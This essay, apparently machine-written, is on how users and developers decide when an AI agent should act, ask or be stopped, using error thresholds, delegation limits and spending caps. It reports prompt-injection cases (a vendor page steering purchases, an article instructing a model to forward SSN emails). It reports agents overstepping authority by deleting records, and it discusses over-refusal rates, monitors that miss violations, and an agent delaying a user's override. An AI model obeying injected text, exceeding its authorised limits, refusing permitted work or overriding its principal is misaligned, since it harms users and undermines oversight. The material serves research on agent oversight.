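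The effect of requiring stronger proof also depends on what must be proved. Requiring stronger proof that a patient has capacity protects her from her own mistakes, whereas requiring stronger proof that she lacks it protects her from her doctors. Because the law presumes capacity, the second reading is more natural in court, where requiring stronger proof in grave cases would make it harder to overrule her.

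English courts no longer vary the standard of proof in this way. In 2008 the House of Lords ruled in a child-protection case that the only civil standard is whether something is more likely than not. Shipsides and colleagues conclude that this rules out a sliding scale of evidence for capacity cases in court, but they think assessors can and should put more time and expertise into the assessment when the risk is high. In *Arskaya v Ukraine*, a man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment, and his doctors took the refusals at face value. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life because the doctors should have established whether his refusals were valid before relying on them.

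### Doing without the concept of capacity

Fogal and Schwan agree that stakes should affect who decides, but they don't think capacity is a good explanation of why. They imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each refuse to have an infected toe amputated, partly out of paranoia. Their abilities are the same and their choices are equally complex. Hansel has other illnesses, so another infection would almost certainly kill him, while Gretel's doctors could treat hers. Fogal and Schwan think the doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel.

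Under the sliding scale, doctors reach this result by judging that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. But Hansel's decision is no less his own than Gretel's is. The doctors would be overruling him for his own good while implying that he had made no decision they needed to respect. A fixed bar is no better, because doctors would have to treat the two patients alike and would be wrong about one of them. Fogal and Schwan would drop the concept of capacity and have doctors measure autonomy separately, then consider openly whether the patient should have the final say.

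A defender of Brock's view can answer that a finding of capacity was always a judgment about who should decide, not only a measure of autonomy. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, a 2017 article, similarly defends a risk-sensitive test as a way to distribute authority over healthcare decisions. Much of the dispute seems to be about what "capacity" means. In Berens and Kim's review, all 12 publications that judged a patient's abilities and her authority to decide in a single step supported the sliding scale, and none of the 7 that separated them did.

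Still, Fogal and Schwan are right that the wording matters to Hansel. If his doctors say he is incapable, he can contest only their assessment of his mental capacity, but if they admit they are overruling him because he would otherwise die, he can also dispute that reason.

### The same claim about AI agents

Suppose that Ana's agent is right 19 times out of 20, both when it books hotels and when it pays people. That is reliable enough for a booking she can cancel, but not for an irreversible transfer of $4,000 to a stranger, because a mistake there would do more harm.

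The version about evidence carries over best to agents. It requires a judgment only of how likely a particular transfer is to be right, not of how much ability the transfer calls for. That likelihood can be weighed against the size of the loss, so nobody has to convert risk into ability. Complexity would be a poor guide here, because a transfer consists of little more than a name and an amount. Putting more effort into grave cases is also easy to copy, since the agent can look for an invoice or Ana can call the payee before the money is sent.

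Several of the medical objections are also much weaker for agents. When Ana holds a payment, she doesn't take away the agent's control over its own life, though how far agents resemble patients is a further question. If she sets the bar, she also decides what counts as harm. And it isn't odd to trust an agent to hold a transfer on evidence too weak to justify sending it.

The rule also has to include the harm from waiting, which is the greater risk with Ana's tax payment. On this view, the worse the possible result of an action is compared with the result of holding it back, the surer one must be that the action is right before letting the agent take it.

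## Calculating when to let an agent act, ask or be stopped

How sure one must be depends on two losses, and a little algebra turns them into a number. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, h the harm if it is wrong and goes ahead, and c the cost of stopping it if it is right. If Ana lets the agent act, she loses h when the action is wrong and nothing when it is right, so her average loss is p × h. If she stops it, she loses c when the action was right and nothing when it was wrong, an average of (1 − p) × c. Stopping is therefore better when

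p × h > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + h)

The fraction on the right is the intervention threshold, the probability of error above which it is better to stop the action. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, so Ana should stop any action more likely to be wrong than right. If the loss from a wrong action is nine times the loss from a needless stop, the threshold falls to one in ten.

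### Ana's three actions in figures

Suppose a wrong hotel booking would cost Ana $15 in time spent cancelling it and looking again, and stopping a right one would cost her $10 in time spent booking it herself. A wrong transfer would lose her the whole $4,000, while holding back a right one for a day would cost her perhaps $40. Getting a refund for a mistaken tax payment would take $20 worth of her time, but stopping a correct one would make her miss the deadline and pay a $200 penalty.

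| Action | Cost of stopping it if right (c) | Harm if wrong (h) | Threshold, c/(c + h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | $10 | $15 | 0.40 |
| Transfer to a new payee | $40 | $4,000 | about 0.01 |
| Tax payment | $200 | $20 | about 0.91 |

Ana should hold the transfer if there is more than about a 1% chance that it is wrong. She should let the tax payment go through unless she is more than 90% sure it is a mistake. Both payments are for $4,000, but the thresholds differ because they depend on the ratio between the loss from letting a wrong payment through and the loss from holding a correct one. A bank that made customers approve every payment above $1,000 would treat these two alike and delay the tax payment, which can't wait.

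The agent that is right 19 times out of 20 has a probability of error, p, of 0.05. This is five times the limit for the transfer but low enough for the tax payment.

The dollar figures are rough guesses, but they don't have to be exact. If a day's delay cost Ana $80 instead of $40, the threshold for the transfer would rise only to 0.02, and the same agent still shouldn't send it. A change of circumstances can matter much more. If the $4,000 is a deposit on a flat that she will lose unless the money arrives tonight, stopping a correct transfer might cost her $2,000, and the threshold would rise to a third, even though the transfer is just as irreversible and the payee just as new.

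### When a question is worth the interruption

The agent can also ask. A question costs Ana a little time and attention, which we can call k. Let q be the probability that she catches the action if it is wrong, and assume that she always approves a right one. Asking then costs her k for certain, plus h whenever the action is wrong and she misses it. Compared with letting the agent act, it saves her p × q × h on average, so it is worth doing when

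p × q × h > k

Asking must also be better than stopping, which it is when k + p × (1 − q) × h is less than (1 − p) × c.

Suppose a question costs Ana $2 and she catches every error, so q = 1. The agent should book without asking if p is below 2/15, or about 0.13, and ask if p is between that and 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. Above 0.80, it should drop the booking, because Ana would very probably refuse anyway.

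An answer from Ana is worth most when p is exactly at the threshold, which is 0.40 for the booking. At that point she loses $6 on average whether or not the agent books the room, so a question that costs her more than $6 is never worth asking. For a user who catches every error, this limit is c × h / (c + h), which is about $40 for the transfer and $18 for the tax payment.

These limits matter when Ana is asleep. If the agent messages her about the tax at ten to midnight and waits for her to wake up, the deadline passes, so asking has the same result as stopping. It could phone her, but if being woken is as bad for her as losing $30, the call costs more than any answer could save. The agent should therefore pay unless the payment is very probably a mistake. Phoning her about the transfer could be worthwhile. If p is 0.05, the call costs her the equivalent of $30, while holding the transfer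 until the next day costs her $38 on average.

### Users who miss errors

Real users miss some errors, and this makes a large difference. The table shows what the agent should do, depending on the chance that the transfer is wrong, if a question still costs Ana $2.

| Wrong transfers that Ana catches | Send without asking | Ask | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | below 0.05% | 0.05% to 95% | above 95% |
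| 90% | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 9% | above 9% |
| Half | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 2% | above 2% |

If she catches only half of the wrong transfers, a quick approval is the wrong safeguard for any transfer with more than about a 2% chance of error. At p = 0.05, sending the money without asking loses her $200 on average. Asking loses her $102, because half of the wrong transfers get through, and holding the transfer for a day loses her $38. Ringing the payee on a number she already has takes $10 worth of her time and catches 99% of wrong transfers, which reduces her average loss to $12.

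The quality of the question can matter more than whether the agent asks one. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks whose outcomes are hard to verify need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Ana can check a payee's name in seconds. But if her agent has summarised a long contract, she can't tell whether it left out an important clause without reading the contract herself, so an "approve" button adds little protection.

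Frequent questions also cause approval fatigue, in which users read each new question less carefully. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later version of the rules that rank a developer's instructions above the user's, warns against asking about trivial actions for this reason. A question about the hotel therefore costs Ana more than $2. If it makes her one percentage point less likely to catch an error when she answers the next question, and that question is about a transfer with p = 0.05, it costs her another $2.

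### Errors that repeat

The calculation so far treats each action separately, although an agent that has misunderstood something may repeat the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's web page contains text telling readers to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent does so and buys from that vendor forty times at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would probably have placed one bad order.

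They work out what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. Let r be the cost of reviewing one action and H the average harm from an unreviewed one, which corresponds to p × h in Ana's case. If errors don't spread, the answer is to review every action when H is greater than r and none otherwise. This is the same as the rule for when to ask a user who catches every error.

If errors do spread, each unreviewed action is more dangerous when the others are unreviewed too. Writing a for the unreviewed share and β for how strongly errors spread, Darapaneni and colleagues put the average cost per action at

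r × (1 − a) + H × a × (1 + β × a)

When H is less than r, this is lowest at a = (r − H) / (2βH), as long as that is at most 1. With β at 1.5, about 78% of actions should go unreviewed if H is 0.3r, but only 8% if H is 0.8r. (The book describes the first ratio as a third, but an exact third gives 67%.) If H is greater than r, someone should review every action.

The book acknowledges that nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent, so the percentages only illustrate the shape of the trade-off. But the reasoning justifies some checks that look wasteful one at a time. At p = 0.05, a hotel booking loses Ana 75 cents on average, too little to justify a $2 question. But if the agent books a room for her every week and has misunderstood which part of town she works in, checking an occasional booking could save her from a string of bad ones.

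### Estimating the probability of error

The user usually has only a vague idea of p, and the agent may be a poor judge of it too. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. How much this matters depends on the threshold. An agent that puts its chance of error at 0.5% when the true figure is 5% will still make the right decision about the hotel. But it will send the transfer when it should have held it, which loses Ana $200 on average.

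Relying on evidence other than the agent's own confidence is safer. Suppose one in fifty of Ana's transfers to new payees is wrong, and a matching invoice turns up ten times as often for right transfers as for wrong ones. Finding such an invoice lowers p from 2% to about 0.2%, well below the threshold, so the agent can send the money. If fraudsters can forge invoices, a matching one is much weaker evidence, because it turns up nearly as often for wrong transfers as for right ones.

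The estimate must also be current. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *BLINDSPOT* that an authorisation may expire before the agent acts on it. They tested 13 models on simulated jobs averaging about fifteen turns, in which the user was sometimes an attacker who adapted to the agent's refusals. They recorded how often each model carried out a forbidden action and how often it refused a permitted one.

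Some models often made both kinds of error. Mistral Large 3 carried out 58% of forbidden actions and wrongly refused 33% of permitted ones, compared with 2% and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing Mistral's threshold would not fix both problems.

When two models' rates are closer, the better choice depends on the stakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 4% and 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12% and 11%. If those rates held for Ana's payments, Claude would be the better choice for transfers as long as at least 1% of them were wrong. Gemini would be better for tax payments unless nearly nine in ten were wrong. The rates are preliminary and should be read with caution. For Llama-3.3-70B, the reported rates for completing permitted tasks and for wrongly refusing them add up to 107%.

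### Harm to others and losses without a price

Ana's figures include only her own losses. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that their purchasing agent also affects the rival vendor's revenue and, if the supplies are needed for safety, the risk to workers, though neither the vendor nor the workers agreed to the delegation. Suppose Ana's agent is about to attach a file to an email, and a mistake would cost her $15 but expose clients to $500 of harm. If a needless stop costs $10, the threshold for stopping the agent is a 0.40 probability of a mistake when only her losses are counted, and about 0.02 when the clients' losses are included.

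Stopping an agent can also harm third parties, so including them in the calculation doesn't always favour intervention. If the $4,000 transfer is a plumber's overdue pay, holding it for a day harms him as well as Ana, which raises c.

The user also cannot always decide how much weight to give other people. Darapaneni and colleagues treat some requirements as fixed, such as the human review that European data protection law requires for decisions with legal effects on a person. A legally required check applies even when its burden outweighs the expected harm.

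If an agent deletes the only photographs of Ana's late father, the loss has no obvious price. She can still weigh it without using money, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of c to h. A threshold of about 0.01 means she would accept up to a hundred needless delays to prevent one wrong transfer. With the tax payment, she would accept ten unnecessary refund claims to avoid one missed deadline. For the photographs, she can ask herself how many times she would be willing to confirm a deletion to save them. If no number seems too high, she may prefer a flat ban on deleting them.

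Even when losses are measured in dollars, their average can be misleading. Losing $4,000 is much worse for someone who then can't pay the rent than for someone with $400,000 in savings. The formula should therefore use the harm the loss would do to Ana, which may be far greater than the dollar amount alone would indicate.

None of this limits her right to override the agent at will. The formula is for deciding what the agent should do when she hasn't given it instructions, and for advising her when she isn't sure.

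### How developers and officials decide when an agent should ask

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a set of considerations for grey areas, not a single mechanical rule. Under this guidance, a model should limit irreversible actions, keep its actions proportionate to the objective, avoid bad surprises and prefer reversible approaches. It should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and effectively. This last consideration gives some weight to c, which much other guidance ignores.

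Under the rules, a model should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially harmful if an instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want, if the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", or if it is unclear where the instruction came from. All three are signs that p is higher than usual. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to a stranger. The model should draft the summary and ask whether the user really wants it to search for and forward those emails.

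In another example, a user wants flights, a hotel and ground transport for a business trip to London. To reduce the burden on the user, the model lists its assumptions once, including a total budget of $4,000, and books everything after a single approval instead of asking about each booking. How far such an approval can replace later ones depends on how well the user can set limits in advance.

OpenAI's rules are less convincing where they tell a model to default to inaction if two of their highest-ranking principles conflict. This is sensible when waiting is cheap. As a general habit it would be wrong for Ana's tax payment, because doing nothing costs her $200. (OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully behave as the rules describe.)

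OpenAI's Operator, the agent that bought the eggs, was supposed to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Declining a task amounts to setting the threshold at zero for everyone. That may be reasonable if the developer can't estimate p or if the possible harm is very large, but it also blocks users for whom the task is safe and urgent.

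Scientists, officials and company researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety also produced ten principles for managing agents. One is interruptibility, meaning that people can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point. The agent must not be able to tamper with the controls that allow this. The developer builds these controls outside the model's reasoning, and whoever deploys the agent decides when to use them, in proportion to the severity of the anomaly they detect.

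The severity of an anomaly is separate from the stakes, however. A slightly unusual amount is a mild anomaly, but it may push an irreversible transfer over a threshold of 0.01. An agent that behaves very oddly while sorting Ana's holiday photographs into albums may not need to be stopped. If the odd behaviour also suggests that the agent is malfunctioning, h should include the actions it might take next.

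The Singapore principle on human oversight comes closer to the formula. It adjusts approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and it lets developers relax approval as an agent proves reliable, which amounts to lowering p. A framework from Singapore's own regulator recommends approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Ana's transfer and her tax payment could both count as high-stakes, so a designer who applied this list without considering the deadline might make the agent wait for approval on both.

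Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets people redirect its coding agent partway through a job without ending it. The company studied how people use its agents and found that the agents asked for input more often as tasks became more complex. That makes sense if complex tasks go wrong more often. But an agent that asked only when it found a task difficult might send Ana's transfer without asking.

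Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email. They also want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to justify asking a person. The formula supports these proposals if waiting does little harm, but not if the agent must act before anyone can answer.

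### The weakest intervention that prevents the harm

Each way of intervening has its own c, and so its own threshold. Suppose that holding the transfer for ten minutes while the agent looks for an invoice costs Ana $1 if the transfer is right. If the hold would expose any error, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/4,001, or about 0.00025. Refusing the transfer until tomorrow costs her $40, so it is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.01. Milder interventions are justified at lower values of p, which is a good reason to give users more choices than a stop button.

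When two interventions would prevent the same harm, Ana should choose the one that costs her less if the action turns out to be right. She should use a stronger one only if the weaker one might fail. Cutting off the agent's access to her bank account would certainly stop the transfer, but it would also block the tax payment, so she would owe a $200 penalty whether or not the transfer was wrong. If she refuses only the transfer and there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent will try again through another service and succeed, her average loss from wrong transfers that still get through is p × $400. Cutting off access is therefore worth the penalty only when p is above one half.

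The guidance from Singapore cites several designs that give people intermediate options. IBM's "containment ladder" starts by slowing down the agent's requests, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, distinguishes between stopping an agent, referring the decision to a person, and having the agent retry with a revised plan. Google Cloud suggests bundling an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them as a unit. If this works, it lowers h, so fewer actions need approval.

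Changing the action can be better than blocking it. When a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, OpenAI would have the model offer to archive them instead of deleting them. The inbox is tidy either way, and the user can move a message back if archiving it was a mistake. OpenAI also recommends making a backup or doing a trial run before an irreversible step. Ana's agent could likewise send the new payee $1 and wait for confirmation before it sends the rest, but only if the payee is someone she knows and can reach, because a fraudster would also confirm that the dollar had arrived.

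The weakest intervention is enough only if it works in time. Correcting the purchasing agent's orders one by one would have been mild, but the vendor's page would have kept misleading the agent, so each new order would have needed another correction. Suspending purchases from that vendor until someone had read the page would have interrupted more work but prevented more of the loss.

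## The view that limits should be set in advance

To weigh each action, someone has to make estimates while the agent waits. Ana could instead set limits in advance. She might decide that her agent may spend up to $100 a month on small purchases, may pay bills only to payees on her list, and must ask about anything else. The agent should then be overridden whenever it goes beyond those limits, even if little is at stake.

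Organisations already delegate this way, as when a company approves an expenses policy and lets its staff take taxis within it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that institutions approve rules instead of every act, and they want the same arrangement for AI agents. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explains that people delegate because their attention and expertise are limited. Judging every payment as it comes up uses the attention that the principal was trying to save by delegating.

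Fixed limits are also predictable. Ana knows before she goes to bed that the agent can't pay a stranger. If something goes wrong, she can compare the payment record with the limit to see whether the agent exceeded it, whereas nobody can look up whether the chance of error was above 1%. A limit works as well when she is asleep as when she is alert, as long as a program outside the model enforces it.

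OpenAI takes a strict form of this view in its rules for models. Before a complex task, the user and the model should agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time, money or data it may use, and when it must pause. OpenAI wants these terms, such as a maximum cost, kept in a structured record so that the platform can enforce them. It also wants the model to stop when a timer runs out and wait for the user to confirm a new scope. The model must stay within the agreed scope even if leaving it seems best for the user, though it may ask for a wider one.

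On this view, overriding an agent can be justified even when it has exceeded its instructions harmlessly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted a few messages, which turn out to be promotions. The deletions do almost no harm, but Emily had asked only for suggestions, and she can no longer rely on the agent to wait for her approval.

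The same researchers' experiment suggests a practical reason to care. They tested four models on 286 tasks, which they developed from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, and they left the forbidden action technically possible each time. The agents took it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so in 17.9% of runs where direct harm would follow and 20.8% where it wouldn't. The agents were hardly more careful when overstepping did damage, so a harmless trespass may be a warning of a harmful one. (The 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use, because the tasks come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong.)

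More reasoning made no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. But the agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't show that making them ask would have the same effect.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that a principal has authorised beforehand. An action falls inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions, which they illustrate with an employee's agent that receives the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

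| Condition | What it asks | In the rebooking example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Is this the task the user meant? | The new flight arrives before the meeting starts |
| Evidentiary | Does the agent rely on permitted and current information? | It uses the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | Does it use an allowed method? | It checks the policy before searching, and releases any held fare if it can't get approval |
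| Institutional | Does it have the authority? | The trip is domestic, the cabin class is the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200 |

An agent may find the perfect flight and still be outside the limits set in advance, for instance because it relied on an old copy of the travel policy. The limits apply to the type of action as well as its content. They may allow the agent to hold a fare and draft a message to colleagues, but not to buy the ticket or send the message.

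The agent acts without asking inside the envelope. It must ask when it reaches the boundary, as when a fare increase comes close to the cap. If an action falls outside the envelope, the agent must refer the decision to someone with more authority or not take the action. Armesto and Kolb don't define how close to the cap an increase must be before the agent has to ask. Their sample specification allows a rise of $200 but not $201 and sets no range in which the agent must ask, so a user who wants to be asked at $195 has to set a margin herself.

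Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Both authors are executives at a company that builds software of this kind.

### Letting the required confidence rise with severity

A program can check whether a fare rose by more than $200, but whether this is the trip the user meant is a matter of interpretation. Armesto and Kolb therefore offer a second version of the envelope, which uses probabilities. If R is the severity of an action, the agent may take it only when

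Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where α is the required level of confidence and never falls as R rises. This combines limits set in advance with the view that the bar should move with the stakes.

If an agent is 97% sure of each of the four conditions, and the doubts are independent, it is only about 89% sure that all four are met. Ana's figures for the single-action threshold imply that a hotel booking needs about 60% confidence and the $4,000 transfer about 99%. The agent could therefore make the booking but not the transfer, for which it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

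Severity alone is a poor guide to α, however, because the tax payment is as large as the transfer but can't wait. If α were also based on the harm from waiting, then with Ana's figures the agent could pay the tax at only 9% confidence.

A defender of fixed limits would object to that, because the agent would be making a payment that it thinks Ana probably never authorised. Someone who cares only about results might accept it, since the tax office will refund a mistaken payment. It would be better for Ana to authorise tax payments explicitly on Sunday, so that her agent can be nearly certain it has permission and the two views agree.

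The probabilistic version is also somewhat less predictable, because Ana can't tell in advance how confident her agent will be. A sensible design would have a program apply limits on amounts, payees and dates exactly, and would use the agent's degree of confidence only for conditions that need interpretation. The agent would then have to respect a $100 cap even if it were 99.9% sure she wanted a $300 purchase.

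### Small purchases that add up

Suppose Ana's agent must ask her before spending more than $10 at once. She is thinking of moving to another city, and the agent buys newspaper articles about that city from an archive for $9 each. By the end of the month, it has bought 50 articles and spent $450 without having to ask her.

The single-action calculation wouldn't have stopped it either. If one article in twenty is useless, each purchase wastes 45 cents on average, less than the $2 a question costs her. This could happen even if the agent made no mistakes. Every article might have seemed worth $9 by itself, but Ana would have stopped after ten or bought a subscription if she had seen the total coming.

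A monthly cap of $100 stops the agent after eleven articles, which cost $99, because a twelfth would bring the total to $108. The agent interrupts her once. Lowering the approval line to $5 would also have brought the purchases to her attention, but the agent would then have had to ask her about every small purchase above that amount.

Armesto and Kolb also argue, in general terms, that authorising each step is necessary but not sufficient, because the sequence as a whole must also meet certain conditions, including one on cumulative risk. Some of these conditions do not depend on the amount of money involved. For example, a firm may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment.

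A cap works only if it counts the right purchases. If Ana's cap resets on the first of the month, the agent can buy eleven articles on the 31st and eleven more the next day, spending $198 in two days. A cap on spending in any 30-day period prevents that. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, tracks spending over rolling periods with daily, weekly and monthly limits.

Limits can also fail when an agent delegates work. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work under the same scope as the original agent, but five sub-agents with a $100 cap each can spend nearly $500 in total. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to narrow each time an agent passes a task on. For money, that means dividing one budget among the sub-agents or having them all draw on it.

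The count must also include permissions the agent has already used. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes an agent with confirmation to make one $500 transfer. If the success message is lost, the agent may send an equivalent request and transfer another $500. A system that only checks whether each request has a new identifier would allow the second transfer.

Some models are bad at this kind of bookkeeping. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had simulated sellers ask agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one example the repeat charge was a tenth of a cent, which no approval line would catch but a check against past receipts would. (The company behind the benchmark runs the service through which the researchers accessed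 the models.)

The wording of a budget also affects how well agents keep to it. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 shopping agents and found that 85% of the results respected an explicit cap, but only 49% came within range when the user asked for a basket costing "around" some amount. Most of the misses cost too little. Ana should therefore state her limits as exact numbers and have her bank enforce the important ones, since 15% of the results broke even an explicit cap.

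### Where fixed limits go wrong

No list of limits is ever complete. Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that agents can come up with actions nobody listed when granting them access, and that standard access permissions don't change when circumstances do. A human agent's actual authority covers what he reasonably believes his principal wants, which fills many of the gaps. Ibrahim and Li would limit the resources an AI agent can touch instead of listing its actions. For example, an agent may edit proposals but not budgets, whatever method it invents. They would also attach conditions to access, such as letting an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network.

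A defender can add that the agent should ask about anything the limits don't cover. If Ana's limits don't mention insurance, the agent has to ask before it buys any, and she learns about the gap. Armesto and Kolb similarly claim that their framework lets someone see ambiguity and decide what to do about it, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

A harder problem for this view is that a permitted act can be disastrous. Suppose Ana lets her agent delete any photograph that her software has marked as a duplicate, and the software has wrongly marked the only pictures of her late father. Deleting them is permitted but defeats the purpose of the permission. The usual reply is that limits don't have to prevent every wrong act, because they also restrict how much damage such an act can do. That is a fair reply about money, since a $100 cap limits the loss to $100, but it doesn't help with the photographs.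 Someone who holds this view needs either a separate rule against irreversible deletion or a check within the limits that becomes stricter as the stakes rise.

Limits can also block what the user wants. Suppose the tax office changes its bank account, and at ten to midnight the new account is not on Ana's list of payees. OpenAI's rule requires the agent to ask her, but she is asleep, so she pays the $200 penalty. The defence of the rule is that an agent allowed to exceed its limits whenever it believes she would approve has no real limits, because an agent that has misunderstood her will also believe she would approve.

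Ana can write some exceptions in advance. For example, she could let the agent pay a verified tax demand of up to $5,000 if the deadline is less than an hour away and she hasn't answered. She can't foresee every case, and strict limits will sometimes cost her money. If the agent records the actions it had to abandon, she can at least see how often the limits stop it.

Caps can also waste money by stopping a job partway through. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports complaints from users whose AI systems reached a usage limit before finishing work the users had already spent money on. An agent could avoid some of this waste by checking before it starts whether the remaining budget is likely to cover the job.

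Finally, limits become outdated. A budget of $100 a month may be too small once Ana starts moving house, and her list of payees may still include a builder she has fallen out with. OpenAI's timer helps because she has to review permissions when they expire. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) assigns accountable people to set, record and revise the limits, while the agent works within a policy it doesn't write.

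Tightening a limit carries different risks from raising one. Armesto and Kolb show that stricter conditions can never add an action to the envelope, as long as the agent isn't given new tools or roles at the same time. Ana can therefore tighten her limits quickly without giving the agent new powers, though she might block something she needs. Raising a limit deserves more care, and *AESP* requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before an agent's budget can go up.

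### Writing limits into an agent's requirements

A user can set a spending cap, but many of an agent's limits depend on decisions its developers made earlier. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) criticizes developers for burying these decisions in prompts and tool settings. It proposes that teams write the decisions into the system's requirements, the document that states what the software must do, and sort the agent's possible actions into three tiers.

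One of their examples is an agent that helps a hospital prepare patients for discharge. In the autonomous tier, it may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists. In the advisory tier, it may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. In the prohibited tier, it may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order, whatever instructions it receives. It must also stop if chart data stays missing for two hours or a clinician overrides it.

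The prohibited tier is compatible with a principal's right to change her mind, because the hospital can still revise the policy. It can't do so through a message in the middle of a task, and this restriction also makes it harder for an impostor to widen the agent's powers.

To keep limits from going stale, Arora and colleagues require new tests whenever the underlying model changes. These tests cover the boundaries between tiers as well as accuracy. They also ask teams to justify using an agent at all. Their second example, a code review tool, fails four of six criteria, and they recommend a simpler program instead. Two experienced practitioners helped them develop the proposal, but nobody has yet tested it on a real system.

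Other proposals from 2026 rank autonomy on a scale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, from only observing, through acting with approval, to acting alone within set limits and passing authority to other agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, and predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three of its five levels.

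Ana wants her agent to book hotels freely but ask before it pays strangers, so a single level of autonomy would be too crude. Sorting actions into tiers suits her better, but tiers alone don't stop the agent from making fifty small purchases. *AI-GRACE* (2026) addresses this by having an organisation approve the whole range of an agent's activity, including the order of its actions and its total exposure.

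### Permitted steps that lead to a forbidden outcome

In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) criticises systems that check operations one at a time. Users authorise a task and care about its outcome, but the checks apply to individual commands. An approval record might show "forty-seven green lights" without showing what outcome the commands will produce. Huang would rather have users approve a desired end state before the agent starts work.

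The criticism is sound, but Huang's main cases don't illustrate it well. The entrepreneur using Replit's agent had written his restrictions in capital letters, and the agent deleted his records anyway. The Meta researcher had told OpenClaw to suggest deletions but not act until she approved, and the agent lost the instruction from its memory. These limits failed because nothing outside the model enforced them. In both cases the user had forbidden a single operation, so a program that refused deletions would have prevented the damage.

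*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

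Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when shown the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps. They approved 24.2% with a third display, which gave the same facts plus a sentence stating the combined consequence, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, since the plausible range after adjustment runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Participants also took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

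Even with the best display, people let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that traces where each file's contents came from and blocks the action on its own if it finds a violation or lacks the evidence to decide. For one agent, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is good evidence for enforcing limits by program, at least where someone can state the limit precisely enough for a program to apply it.

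Some restrictions can't be enforced by checking a single run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, imagine a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not let the reasons for her busy hours affect what it offers. Suppose she is free at the same times in two weeks, and the assistant offers different slots only because one week's busy hour is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind, since finding one requires comparing the two weeks.

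## The view that an agent may question or delay a mistaken override

Limits and monitors restrain the agent, but users make mistakes too. When Ana cancels her tax payment because she has confused it with last month's, the agent can see from both records that they cover different periods. It could spare her the penalty by telling her so. Defenders of this view would let the agent question the cancellation, and some would also let it delay or refuse.

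### Intelligent disobedience

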